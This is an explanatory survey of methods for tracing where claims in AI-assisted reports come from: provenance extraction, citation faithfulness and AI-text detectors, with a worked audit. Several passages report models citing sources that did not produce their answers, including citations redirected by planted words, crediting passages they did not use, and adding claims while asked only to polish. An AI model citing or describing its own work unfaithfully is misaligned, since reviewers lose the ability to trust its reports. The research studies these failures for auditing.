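A link to a 35-page document is of little use if the reviewer has to read all of it. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, faced this problem while helping journalists extract officers' names from police use-of-force records. They developed a way to find a short excerpt from which the same model gives the same answer as it does from the full document.

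Let L(T, Q) be the answer that model L gives to question Q when it has the full text T. A part of the text, P, is *verifiable provenance* if

L(P, Q) = L(T, Q),

where answers that differ only in wording count as equal. The extract is *minimal* if removing any one of its sentences changes the answer.

One way to find a minimal extract is to remove one sentence at a time from the full text and ask the model the question again. For papers of about 9,000 tokens, this took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as the original question. The team's program, BLIP, first divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer. It gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on until the model gives its original answer again, switching to a faster search if this takes too long. It then removes sentences from those blocks, restoring any whose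 removal changes the answer.

Across five collections of documents, the recommended version of BLIP cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as the original question and took between 4 and 10 seconds. Its extracts contained about 3 to 11 per cent of the text. They always reproduced the answer, because BLIP accepts only extracts that do. When three models simply named the sentences behind an answer, those sentences reproduced it in 37 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the documents.

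But an answer can be wrong even if an extract reproduces it. If a model misreads a police record and names the wrong officer, it may misread the extract in the same way. An extract can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the question is when a paper was published, and one extract gives the correct year only because the paper's reference list includes another work from that year.

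A minimal extract can also be inadequate for averages and similar calculations, because part of the data can give the same result as the whole. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, but an extract containing only the number 3 would give the same average. In the clinic's records, a single month in which missed appointments fell from 50 to 41 would also give 18 per cent, but it would not support a claim about the whole three months.

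BLIP can search for several different extracts so that a person can reject the irrelevant ones. Finding up to five raised the cost to about 1.8 times that of the original question. An auditor should also ask the question without any source text. If the model gives the same answer, it may have learned the answer in training, so getting that answer again from an extract shows very little.

### Tying figures to the data behind them

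The best evidence link for a calculated figure, such as the clinic's 18 per cent, is the calculation itself. Bond, Piscitelli and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents*, put such calculations inside the text using Fluid, a programming language that tracks the data behind each result.

In a transparent version of the clinic report, the author would replace "18 per cent" with a short piece of code that subtracts the later total from the earlier one and divides the difference by the earlier total. The page would still display "18 per cent", but a reader who moved the cursor over it would see the two totals, 500 and 410. If someone found 20 more missed appointments and corrected 410 to 430, the page would display "14 per cent". Code can also produce words. In the team's main example, "does not further improve" becomes "further improves" when the results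 in the table change.

Few authors would write this code by hand, so the team built a tool in which one AI agent finds phrases that code could generate from the data and another writes the code. A program runs the code and checks that the result matches the author's text. If it doesn't, the second agent tries again. If the two still don't match, the author can reject the code or, if the text was wrong, accept the calculated value. The tool can find errors in a report as well as document its figures.

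Using GPT-4o, the tool produced correct code for 74.9 per cent of phrases from scientific papers when it was given the value the code should produce, and for 57.1 per cent when it was not. It succeeded 97 per cent of the time with highest and lowest values, but only 20 per cent of the time with differences and never with rankings. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

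Code that displays the right number can still be wrong. In one case, the agent mistakenly looked up the time for a system called LSTM2 instead of LSTM. The team discovered this by changing the data and checking whether the text changed correctly. Of 300 test runs, 121 contained at least one error of this kind, although 42 of those eventually succeeded. An auditor can run the same check by changing the clinic's 410 and seeing whether the percentage changes as it should.

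The method works only for claims that follow from the data. For example, no calculation on the two totals could produce the claim "the reminders caused the fall". Bond and colleagues also expect difficulty with phrases such as "slightly better" and "sharply declining", whose meaning depends on judgement and context.

### Having the model name its sources as it writes

PaperTrail and BLIP look for evidence after a model has written its answer. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add evidence links as it writes. After each sentence it writes, the model names the source document and a sentence within it, and labels the relation between the two sentences as one of three types.

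| Relation | What the model does | Example from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Copies or closely paraphrases a source | Repeats that patients missed 410 appointments |
| Compression | Summarises one or more source sentences | Combines separate descriptions of two text messages into "patients receive two reminders" |
| Inference | Draws a conclusion that the sources support | Concludes from the totals of 500 and 410 that missed appointments fell by 18 per cent |

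The team gave each model a score out of 100 that combined how many of its links were correct with how many of the correct links it included. GenProve scored 51.2. The best of the 14 other models, GLM-4.5, scored 44.6, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.9 and GPT-5 scored 17.9. The comparison favours GenProve, because only GenProve was trained on the team's examples.

A link counted as correct only if it matched the document, sentence and relation in a reference answer. When only the document had to match, GenProve scored 92.4, so it was much better at finding the right document than at identifying the exact sentence and how it supported the claim. Models did best on quotation, which auditors can check easily, and considerably worse on compression and on inference, where auditors need the most help.

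Even a correct GenProve link does not show that the cited source influenced what the model wrote. GPT-4o proposed the links in the training examples, and human experts checked that they supported the answers, so GenProve learned to name sources that people accept as support.

### Supporting sources and actual sources

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate this problem with a question about the capital of Germany. A model might read in a document that the capital is Berlin and cite the document. Or it might recall the answer from training, notice that the document agrees, and cite it. The answer and citation would be the same in both cases, but the document would be the source of the answer only in the first.

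A citation can be called *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* if, in addition, the model had the document when it answered and the document influenced the answer. Some systems write an answer first and then search for documents to cite. Their citations can be correct but are not faithful by this definition, because the search played no part in producing the answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily they could get a model to switch its citation to an irrelevant source. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, five passages and a question, and told it to end each sentence with a citation. They then copied four words from its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing an article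 about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the article was still available.

The citation moved for 9 to 15 per cent of cited sentences in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 per cent in a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that other teams had trained to search for correct answers did no better overall, and one did slightly worse. Wallat and colleagues had found rates of up to 57 per cent in a similar test of an older model, but had not checked how often the model would cite the same passages without the added words.

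This check can make a large difference. Khan and Bhuyan added words to passages that the model already cited for something else. The model had cited those passages every time before the change, and it cited them somewhere in 79 to 90 per cent of its new answers, so the later rate is not alarming in itself.

Another possible explanation for the main result is that the model was following its instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage did contain the copied words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not examine individual cases to settle it. Their experiment shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but it does not measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

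Asking a model whether it used a source is of limited help. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) compared a model's answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a passage, to find out when the passage had influenced the answer. The model credited the passage in 98 per cent of cases where it had influenced the answer, but also in 65 per cent of cases where it had not. If half of all passages were influential, a "yes" from the model would be right only 60 per cent of the time (98/(98 + 65)), while a "no" would be right about 95 per cent of the time. After special training, the model credited 86 to 92 per cent of the influential passages and 21 to 38 per cent of the others, so under the same assumption a "yes" would be right roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

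An auditor with access to the same model can remove a source and ask the question again. If the answer changes consistently, the original answer probably depended on the source. If it stays the same, the model may still have used the source the first time and relied on its training the second. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that researchers cannot tell whether a citation is faithful from inputs and outputs alone, and have to examine the model's internal calculations. Few reviewers of a clinic report could examine those calculations.

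### When a reviewer needs the actual source

Where a claim actually came from matters little when the cited evidence entails the claim and the reviewer can check that it does, as with the fall of 18 per cent.

How an analyst found a source matters more when the evidence only makes a claim more likely, as with the claim that the reminders caused the fall. Suppose one analyst reads ten trials of text reminders, concludes that they usually work, and cites the best trial. Another accepts the model's explanation, asks it for a trial that agrees, and cites the same one. The second analyst may never have looked for trials in which reminders failed. Looking up the source would expose a fabricated citation, but it wouldn't reveal this problem. The reviewer should ask how the analyst found the trial and what else the search turned up.

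Two reports that cite different trials can also look independent even when both analysts took their conclusion from the same model and found the trials afterwards. Their agreement then adds no evidence beyond the trials themselves.

In law, people may use the stated reasons for one decision to predict the next. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) examines cases in which a model cites a real legal authority and describes it accurately, but its verdict does not depend on that authority. A lawyer who relied on the model's explanation might expect the verdict to change if the law changed, but the model would reach the same verdict.

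For the clinic report, the analyst can show the order of events by adding dates to the evidence link: "Trial found on 5 March, after the model suggested the explanation on 3 March." A reviewer would then know that the trial was not the analyst's original reason for the claim. The trial could still have been the source of the model's suggestion, if the model's training data included it.

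## Inferring the model's contribution from the finished text

If the clinic's analyst kept no log, put no dates on the evidence links and has since left, the auditor has only the report. A detector, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a finished text or how much of it, may still give some indication of the model's contribution. Most detectors use wording to judge who wrote the text, but a few newer ones try to identify who contributed the ideas.

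### How detectors came to handle mixed text

The first detectors classified a whole document as either human-written or AI-written. Some detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since AI text tends to use likelier words than human text. Others are trained on large collections of human and AI texts.

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't suit a report that a person and a model wrote together. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of mixed text in *EditLens*. If the analyst writes one paragraph and the model writes the next, each word has one author, and a detector can look for the boundary. If the model paraphrases the analyst's paragraph, the result expresses the analyst's ideas in sentences the model has reworded, and it makes little sense to assign each word to either of them. Span ownership doesn't suit paraphrased text either, because it credits the whole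 paraphrase to the model.

The team therefore built a detector, also called EditLens, that estimates how much AI editing a text has undergone. They collected human-written reviews, stories, web articles and news reports from before 2022, and had three models edit them. The requests came from a list of 303, ranging from fixing mistakes to adding detail. If x is the original text and y the edited one, the amount of editing is

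Δ(x, y) = 1 − sim(x, y),

where sim is a measure of similarity between 0 and 1. One version of the measure compares embeddings of the two texts. The other counts the phrases in the edited text that have a close match in the original. EditLens learned to estimate Δ from y alone, because an auditor rarely has the original.

Studies of detectors usually report an F1 score. It combines *precision*, the share of a detector's flags that are correct, with *recall*, the share of the relevant cases that it flags:

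F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

EditLens had an average F1 of 90.4 per cent when sorting texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated, while GPTZero, the best existing detector in the comparison, scored 72.7 per cent. The gap was widest for AI-edited texts, where EditLens scored 86.8 per cent and GPTZero 50.9 per cent. EditLens's average fell on kinds of text that were absent from its training data, to 86.6 per cent on emails and 85.0 per cent on the output of another model.

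The score also fell, as it should, in 89 per cent of AI-written documents that people edited. Among nine standard requests in the writing assistant Grammarly, "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest.

Claims can change even when the score is low. Replacing "may" with "will" hardly affects the similarity of two long texts, and the team treated very small differences as no AI editing. The phrase-matching version also ignores deletions, so a model could remove every "perhaps" from a report without raising the score. A high score is ambiguous too, because a model can reword every sentence without changing any claims.

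### Finding the words a model changed

An auditor would learn more from a detector that pointed to particular words. *HACo-Det* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether existing methods could do this. The team had four models paraphrase selected passages in 11,200 human-written news articles, stories, scientific papers and Wikipedia entries. These passages made up about 36 per cent of the words on average. The team labelled each word in them as AI-written unless it also appeared in the original passage.

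Methods based on predictability had an average F1 of 0.462 for single words, about the same as random guessing. DeBERTa, a small language model that Su and colleagues trained for the task, reached 0.831 for words and 0.966 for sentences. It also estimated the AI share of a document to within two percentage points on average. But it did much worse on another collection of texts, which models had revised in a different way. The researchers consider the problem "far from solved".

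Even a perfect score on this test would be little evidence that a detector can tell where claims came from, because every AI passage in the test paraphrases something a person wrote. A detector that labelled every word correctly would mark large parts of each text as AI-written, although a person had contributed nearly all the claims.

MixDetect, a newer detector from Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, separates how widely a model edited a text from how heavily. For each word, it estimates the probability that a model edited it, and how large the edit was if so. From these estimates it calculates the scope Q, which is the proportion of words affected, and the intensity M, which is the average size of the edits. The overall amount of editing is

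S = Q × M.

Suppose a model lightly changes 40 words of a 100-word passage, with an intensity of 0.25, and inserts 10 new words in another passage, with an intensity of 1. S is 0.1 in both cases. The second passage is more likely to contain a new claim, and an auditor could identify it by looking at Q and M separately.

Bao and colleagues trained MixDetect on the EditLens texts. Given one edited and one unedited word, it scored the edited word higher 88.5 per cent of the time. It also classified whole texts as human, AI-edited or AI-generated with an average F1 of 91.6 per cent, compared with 88.1 per cent for a small public version of EditLens. MixDetect scored 86.5 per cent on emails.

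MixDetect distinguishes a person's revisions from a model's fairly well when a person wrote the original. In 86 sets of essays, the average score stayed at about 0.011 after people revised their drafts, but was 0.594 for AI revisions of the same drafts. MixDetect was less reliable when experts edited AI-generated answers, which is the kind of text an analyst produces by tidying up a model's draft. The experts' edits should have lowered the score, but did so in only 66 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on the version.

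Changes in certainty remain hard to find. If a model deletes "may", there is no word left for MixDetect to mark. If it changes "suggests" to "indicates", the edit affects one word and hardly changes the meaning, so its intensity should be low. MixDetect's intensity estimates are also rough. For replaced words, their correlation with the true values is only 0.38. Bao and colleagues warn against using MixDetect as the sole basis for serious decisions about a person.

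### Separating the creator from the editor

Text is mixed both when a model polishes a person's draft and when a person disguises a model's draft, but an auditor would want to treat the two cases differently. *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes RACE, a detector designed to tell them apart. In the paper's terms, the *creator* is whoever laid out the content and its logic, and the *editor* is whoever controlled the final wording.

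RACE infers a text's creator by dividing the text into clauses and labeling the relations between them, such as contrast, cause or elaboration. In the study's data, human creators more often attributed statements to sources and placed events in time, while models more often elaborated or gave causes. Editing left much of this pattern in place. On a scale where 1 means the same mix of relations, human texts averaged 0.92 against their AI-polished versions and 0.84 against AI-generated texts. Individual texts varied by about as much as the difference between these two averages.

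The team set RACE to wrongly assign at most 1 per cent of other texts to each class. The table shows how many texts of each class it recognised at that setting.

| Class | Creator | Final wording | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Person | Person | 99.0% |
| AI-polished | Person | Model | 83.6% |
| AI-generated | Model | Model | 74.2% |
| Humanised | Model | Altered to seem human | 75.4% |

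These results come from a single collection of texts, and RACE was trained on similar ones. When the team left one kind of writing out of the training data and tested RACE on it, the average fell to 76 per cent for research papers, 60 per cent for essays, 44 per cent for news and 31 per cent for creative writing. Nobody has reported results for office reports. Li and colleagues advise against acting on RACE's predictions without checking them by hand.

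RACE also assigns only one creator to each text. The clinic's analyst planned the report and wrote most of it, so "human" would be the right answer even though the model supplied the explanation for the fall. Zou and colleagues make the same objection to RACE.

### Why rules that allow only polishing are hard to enforce

Several scientific conferences let reviewers polish their reviews with a model but require the content to be their own. This is in effect a rule about where claims come from, and organisers may be tempted to enforce it with tools that detect who wrote the text. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested whether that would work.

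They started with 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier. They had models polish these reviews, expand their main points, or write new reviews of the same papers from scratch, which brought the collection to 50,156 reviews. Of the five detectors they then ran, the two commercial ones, Pangram and GPTZero, did best. Both can label a review "AI", "Mixed" or "Human", and the table gives the share each labelled "AI". The AI reviews in the table are from the team's harder set, which came from newer models and more varied prompts.

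| How the review came about | Pangram 3.0 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it alone | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| A model polished a person's review | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| A model expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| A model wrote it from the paper and a basic prompt | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The rule allows reviewers to polish their text with AI, so each "AI" label on a polished review could lead to a false accusation. Saha and colleagues note that a 3 per cent error rate across the 75,000 reviews at a large conference in 2025 could lead to 2,250 false accusations. That figure assumes that every reviewer polishes. If a third did, Pangram would still wrongly flag about 775 reviews.

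The error rate also depended on which model did the polishing. Pangram flagged 0.5 per cent of the reviews that GPT-5 had polished and 5.5 per cent of those that Qwen-3 had polished. The team trained a detector specifically for peer reviews, which reduced the overall rate to 1.4 per cent. But the rate for reviews polished by Qwen-3 rose to 11.5 per cent when the training data contained none from that model, which is a problem for organisers because they can't know which models reviewers will use next year.

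The third row of the table is the most worrying for an auditor of claims. It covers reviews whose main points came from a person, yet Pangram labelled only 5.8 per cent of them "Mixed". Saha and colleagues therefore doubt Pangram's published estimate that AI wrote 21 per cent of the reviews at one 2026 conference, because some of those reviews may have contained a person's criticisms in a model's words. The same caution applies to what detector firms have reported about consultancies.

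Reviewers can also break the rule by accident. Models were more likely to add new points while "polishing" if the reviewer attached the paper, did not tell the model to preserve the content, or set a word limit longer than the draft. Pangram labelled about 20 per cent of such reviews "AI". An organiser who checks a flagged review might find a point that the model added, but the reviewer might not know it was there.

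The team also compared each review with 45 that models had written about the same paper. Reviews with more AI involvement were more similar to the models' reviews on average, but the groups overlapped a lot. A detector using these similarities wrongly flagged 4 to 8 per cent of polished reviews. An auditor could similarly ask several models to explain the fall in missed appointments and check whether they all attribute it to the reminders. But people also reach obvious conclusions, so a match with a model's answer is weak evidence that the model supplied it.

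Further rewriting generally makes detectors less reliable, so an auditor should not treat the absence of a flag as evidence that a person wrote a passage alone.

### How many flags are right

Even a good detector can produce many false flags when a human wrote most of the report. Suppose the clinic report has 200 sentences and the model wrote 20 of them. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the model's sentences and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the analyst's would flag 18 of the model's 20 sentences and 9 of the analyst's 180. So a flagged sentence would have only a two-in-three chance of being the model's.

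If b is the proportion of sentences the model wrote, r the proportion of those that the detector catches, and f the proportion of human sentences that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = br / (br + (1 − b)f).

The same detector is much more or less trustworthy depending on b, which the auditor usually doesn't know.

| Sentences by the model, out of 200 | Expected true flags | Expected false flags | Share of flags that are right |
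|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6 | 9.8 | 27% |
| 20 | 18 | 9 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 5 | 95% |

Looking at the total number of flags may not avoid this problem. In 2026 the organisers of one conference track rejected 178 papers for substantial AI use, judging by the share of each paper's passages that Pangram had flagged. They also used other safeguards, including authors' declarations. Saha and colleagues point out that a paper only polished by AI would be very unlikely to have half its passages flagged if the errors were independent. But they may not be, because a writer whose style triggers one false flag may trigger many.

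The 18 correct flags still concern only the wording. If the model had merely tidied the analyst's notes in 12 of those sentences, only 6 of the 27 flags would point to a claim the model supplied. The explanation the analyst typed from memory would probably not be among those 6.

### Detecting ideas instead of wording

IdeaLens, the detector by Rajendhran and colleagues that flagged many human-written stories based on AI plans, avoids some of these problems because its input doesn't include the original wording. Another model first reduces the document to an outline in which each item has a role, such as "evaluation", and a short description of the content. IdeaLens then estimates from the outline whether the ideas came from a person or a model.

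The team had no large collection of documents in which the origins of the claims were known, so they used a million web documents that Pangram had labelled entirely human or entirely AI. They assumed that the words and ideas in each document had the same source. To check that the outlines made the difference, they trained a second detector on the full text of the same documents with the same labels.

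Models then wrote documents from increasingly detailed human plans. When the prompt gave only the topic, IdeaLens flagged 94.9 per cent of the documents as AI. When it gave a full outline of a human-written document, IdeaLens flagged 6.8 per cent, while the detector trained on full text still flagged 86.5 per cent. When the plans came from AI, IdeaLens flagged over 96 per cent of documents at every level of detail, so more detail did not lower the rate by itself.

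IdeaLens also looks more suitable than Pangram for enforcing a rule that allows only polishing. It flagged 0.5 per cent of human essays after a model made minor corrections, and 2.6 per cent after a model rewrote them while keeping the content. But even the lower rate would mean 375 false accusations among 75,000 polished reviews.

For the clinic report, IdeaLens would give one answer for the whole document. If the analyst contributed 20 claims and the model contributed one, "human" would be a reasonable answer, but it would not help the auditor find the model's claim.

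Other attempts to infer who contributed the ideas have had less success. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) tested whether models could distinguish 36 research proposals written by people working with AI from 34 written by people working with other people. The best model, GPT-4.1, reached an average F1 of 0.67, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing. The sample is small, but people had contributed to every proposal, as they do to most jointly written reports.

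An auditor who has the prompt can try to measure the person's contribution by how well the prompt predicts the final text, but Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) show in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* that a writer can easily manipulate this measure. They told the model to copy a few random identification codes from the prompt. The codes are almost impossible to predict without the prompt, so copying them greatly increased the person's measured contribution. An article requested with only a title could then score as more human than one requested with its key ideas. The same articles averaged 85 per cent human with one prompt on record and 15 per cent with another. A clinic report full of appointment numbers might get a high score for the same reason, whether the person or the model had explained the fall.

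### A dataset of claims with known origins

Zou and colleagues built the closest thing to the tool an auditor needs, a detector that estimates the origin of each claim. They collected 4,057 scientific papers and 12,660 human reviews, mostly from a machine-learning conference between 2017 and 2021, before reviewers could easily have used a chatbot. They then used GPT-4o, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 to produce reviews with three levels of model involvement, with the human reviews serving as a fourth level.

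| Level | What the model received | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Nothing | Nothing |
| Polish | The complete human review | Paraphrased it |
| Expand | The paper and 3 to 5 weaknesses copied word for word from a human review | Developed them into a full review |
| AI review | The paper and one of 34 differently worded requests | Wrote a review from scratch |

Every sentence in a human review counted as human in origin, and every sentence in an AI review as AI in origin. The two middle levels needed sentence-by-sentence labels, because a model can add something even when it is only supposed to polish. GPT-4o compared each sentence with the human material the model had received, and labelled it human if that material fully entailed it, hybrid if the material entailed part of it, and AI if the material entailed none of it.

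An auditor who has the writer's notes can apply the same test by hand. If the clinic analyst wrote "down 18 per cent, cause unknown" in the notes, a sentence such as "Missed appointments fell because of the reminders" would be hybrid.

GPT-4o initially labelled 82 to 91 per cent of the polished sentences as human, depending on which model had polished them. In the expanded reviews, it labelled 69 per cent of the sentences written by GPT-4o as hybrid and 27 per cent as human. For sentences written by DeepSeek, the figures were 86 per cent hybrid and 7 per cent human. DeepSeek may have added more, or GPT-4o may have matched its own paraphrases to their source more easily. The labels depend on one model's threshold between full and partial entailment, and people might use a different threshold.

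The final test data also contain few examples of a model adding a claim to a person's review. For each model, at least about 96 per cent of the sentences labelled AI come from reviews that the model wrote from scratch. For GPT-4o, only 23 of the 20,500 polished sentences are labelled AI. A detector could therefore do well on AI claims by recognising reviews written entirely by AI.

### Training a detector to ignore style

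In this dataset, who wrote a sentence strongly predicts who contributed its claim. A detector that learns to recognise a model's style will therefore often identify the claim's origin correctly without using the claim's content. Zou and colleagues trained their detector, InsightShield, in two stages to discourage this reliance on style.

In the first stage, a language model reads the sentence, the sentences on either side and the paper, and turns them into a list of numbers. One classifier uses the list to predict the claim's origin, and another uses it to predict who wrote the words. Training minimises

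L₁ = L(origin) + 0.5 × L(authorship),

where each L measures how wrong the predictions are. After this stage, the system was right about origin roughly 87 per cent of the time and about authorship roughly 96 per cent of the time. The second figure shows that the numbers contain a lot of information about style, which the system may be using to guess the origin.

The second stage freezes both classifiers and adds a component that alters the list of numbers. The component has to make the old classifiers do no better than random guessing, while a new classifier still predicts the origin from the altered list. This stage minimises

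L₂ = L(new origin) + λ × L(confusion),

where L(confusion) measures how far the old classifiers are from random guessing. The weight λ rises from 0 to almost 1 during training, so the new classifier can learn the task before the pressure to discard the old cues becomes strong.

The team also wanted the detector to use the paper, so they paired some training sentences with a similar but wrong paper and trained the detector to recognise the mismatch.

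The method cannot guarantee that InsightShield ignores style, since the new classifier might use stylistic cues that the old ones did not. The team tested this by having GPT-4o rewrite the AI-written sentences. The first rewrite removed cues such as hedges, emphatic adjectives and the first person. The second reduced each sentence to a short, plain statement. For example, advice to add an experiment became a statement that the experiment was absent. The table gives InsightShield's average F1 scores, weighted by how common each origin was.

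| Model that produced the reviews | Original sentences | Style cues removed | Plain statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 79% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 93% | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92% | 70% | 68% |

InsightShield's score therefore fell from about 93 per cent to between 66 and 68 per cent. This is still well above the roughly 40 per cent that labelling every sentence human would score on the GPT-4o data. The second stage of training helped, since without it the score for plain statements was 58 per cent for GPT-4o and 47 per cent for DeepSeek.

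However, InsightShield did not clearly outperform every older method. RACE, which the team adapted to the task, scored 66 per cent on GPT-4o's plain statements and 67 per cent on Gemini's, almost the same as InsightShield. It did much worse on DeepSeek's, at 55 per cent. The Gemini test is also easier than it looks, because it contains none of the expanded reviews and only 2 per cent of its sentences are hybrid.

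The plain-statement scores could be too high because the team didn't rewrite the sentences from human reviews, which make up a quarter of the GPT-4o test. A detector could label these sentences human based on their natural wording rather than their claims. The scores could also be too low, because the rewriting removed recommendations, evaluations and references to numbered tables and sections, and some of these are part of a claim rather than its style. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

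The detector is also less accurate on text from a model it was not trained on. InsightShield scored 67 per cent on GPT-4o's plain statements when trained on GPT-4o's reviews, but 56 per cent when trained on Gemini's or DeepSeek's. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.1 from 2025, and the newer Gemini model is small. Analysts now use stronger models, whose contributions may be harder to distinguish from a person's.

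### What a claim's content reveals

Zou and colleagues also examined what information each claim required. GPT-4o sorted the claims into five groups.

| What the claim required | Human | Hybrid | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge of the field, without the paper | 18.0% | 29.8% | 44.5% |
| Something the paper already stated | 21.9% | 28.5% | 38.6% |
| Reasoning from the paper's evidence | 3.2% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
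| Outside knowledge, such as earlier research | 28.0% | 13.0% | 2.7% |
| The reviewer's experience or judgement | 28.9% | 25.3% | 11.1% |

The first two groups account for 83.1 per cent of AI claims and 39.9 per cent of human ones. The difference arose because people more often brought in something that was not in the paper. Deeper reasoning about the paper was rare in claims of every origin and did not account for the difference.

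An auditor can ask what someone would need to know to make a given claim in the clinic report. "Reminders reduce missed appointments" requires only general knowledge, but "The receptionist who used to phone patients left in March" is much more likely to have come from someone who works there, because it requires knowledge of the clinic.

Dependence on outside knowledge is stronger evidence for a human source than generic content is for a model. Suppose an auditor initially thinks a claim is equally likely to have come from a person or a model. If the claim depends on outside knowledge, the probability that it came from a person rises to 91 per cent (28.0 / (28.0 + 2.7)). If it is generic or already in the source material, the probability that it came from the model rises to 68 per cent (83.1 / (83.1 + 39.9)). But this second probability falls to 19 per cent if the model supplied only one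 in ten of all claims, so the auditor should not conclude that a model supplied the clinic's explanation merely because it is obvious.

These figures come from models that were given only the paper. A model that can search the web can bring in earlier research, and one with access to the clinic's emails could mention the receptionist. The percentages therefore probably overstate how well outside knowledge identifies a human contribution today.

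A claim's origin was also a poor guide to its quality. Zou and colleagues found no reliable link between the amount of human involvement and review quality, partly because the three models judging correctness often disagreed. Human claims were more specific, with 23.4 per cent naming something concrete such as a table or an equation, compared with 4.3 per cent of AI claims. Specific claims are easier to check but not necessarily right.

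### When neighbouring sentences have different origins

InsightShield uses the sentences before and after the one it is classifying, and these often indicate the answer. In the dataset, the next sentence is human-written after 90 per cent of human claims and AI-written after 96 per cent of AI claims. When the two neighbours had the same origin, InsightShield scored 96 per cent. When they had different origins, it scored 53 per cent, slightly worse than the 55 per cent it scored without them.

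The team then replaced the neighbours with sentences from unrelated reviews. When the new neighbours had the same origin as the sentence in question, the score was 93 per cent, about the same as with the real ones. When they had a different origin, it fell to 32 per cent. InsightShield was apparently using the neighbours more as evidence of who was contributing in that part of the review than as context for the claim.

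This is a serious problem for an auditor, who most needs help where origins change within a passage. In the clinic report, the explanation is the model's only claim in a paragraph that otherwise came from the analyst. InsightShield was usually wrong in the experiment that resembles this case, where the neighbouring sentences had a different origin. These scores also appear to come from the original sentences, with all their stylistic cues intact.

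The dataset also leaves out reviews that a model wrote and a person then edited, which are common. Zou and colleagues explain that to include them, they would have needed experts to edit AI reviews while software tracked every change, and that people may edit differently when they know someone will examine their edits. Real reviewing systems rarely record the history of edits.

The clinic's analyst restated the model's explanation in new words rather than just editing the model's text. In Rajendhran and colleagues' test, IdeaLens missed about a third of the human-written stories, even though a model had supplied the whole plot of each. The model contributed only one explanation to the clinic report, which would probably be harder to detect.

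## A worked audit of one passage

An auditor who has earlier versions of a text can look up when a claim appeared instead of inferring its origin from style. The clinic's analyst kept no versions, so this section uses another invented example, in which a hospital analyst saved five versions of one paragraph. The paragraph is about a discharge checklist, which nurses go through with patients before they leave, and readmissions, which are returns to the hospital within a month.

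| Version | Made by | Text |
|---|---|---|
| V0 | Analyst | Notes: "Checklist on 3 wards. Readmissions 18% to 15%. Staffing also up." |
| V1 | Model | "Readmissions fell from 18% to 15% on three wards that used a discharge checklist. The checklist was associated with the fall, though staffing also rose. Other hospitals report similar gains." |
| V2 | Analyst | "Readmissions fell from 18% to 15% on three wards that used a discharge checklist. The checklist was associated with the fall. Other hospitals report similar gains." |
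| V3 | Model | "A discharge checklist reduced readmissions from 18% to 15% on three wards. Other hospitals report similar gains." |
| V4 | Analyst | The text of V3, followed by "All wards should use the checklist." |

The analyst cut the staffing clause in V2 because the report was too long, and then asked the model only to "polish this paragraph".

### The procedure

1. List the claims in the final version, splitting any sentence that makes more than one. Then look through the earlier versions for claims that have disappeared.
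2. For each claim, find the earliest version that entails it.
3. Note who made that version and what request, if any, led to it.
4. Record every change in the claim's strength or scope, including any weaker form it had in earlier versions.
5. Label the claim human, model or hybrid according to who contributed its substance, or "drifted" if it reached its present strength without anyone deciding on it.
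6. Note what evidence and which other claims it rests on.

In the second step, for example, V0 does not entail that the checklist caused the fall, because its notes could all be true even if the extra staff had caused the whole fall. The phrase "was associated with" in V1 and V2 does not entail it either, and V3 is the first version that does.

A fixed scale helps with the fourth step. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) sorts researchers' conclusions into causal, conditional causal, correlational and none. Words such as "lead to" and "effective in" mark a causal claim, while "associated with" and "linked with" mark a correlational one. On this scale, the claim about the checklist goes from none in V0 to correlational in V1 and causal in V3. The scale doesn't capture the caveat the analyst cut in V2, because "was associated with" stayed in place, so the auditor should record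 lost caveats separately.

| Claim | First entailed by | Made by | Change in strength or scope | Label | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three wards used the checklist | V0 | Analyst | None | Human | Ward records |
| Readmissions there fell from 18% to 15% | V0 | Analyst | None | Human | Hospital data |
| The checklist caused the fall | V3 | Model | Correlational in V1, lost its caveat in V2, causal in V3 | Drifted | The fall in readmissions |
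| Other hospitals report similar gains | V1 | Model | Same words, but a causal meaning from V3 | Model | No source |
| All wards should use the checklist | V4 | Analyst | None | Human | The causal claim and, less directly, the comparison with other hospitals |
| Staffing also rose (missing from V4) | V0 | Analyst | Cut in V2 | Human | Staff records |

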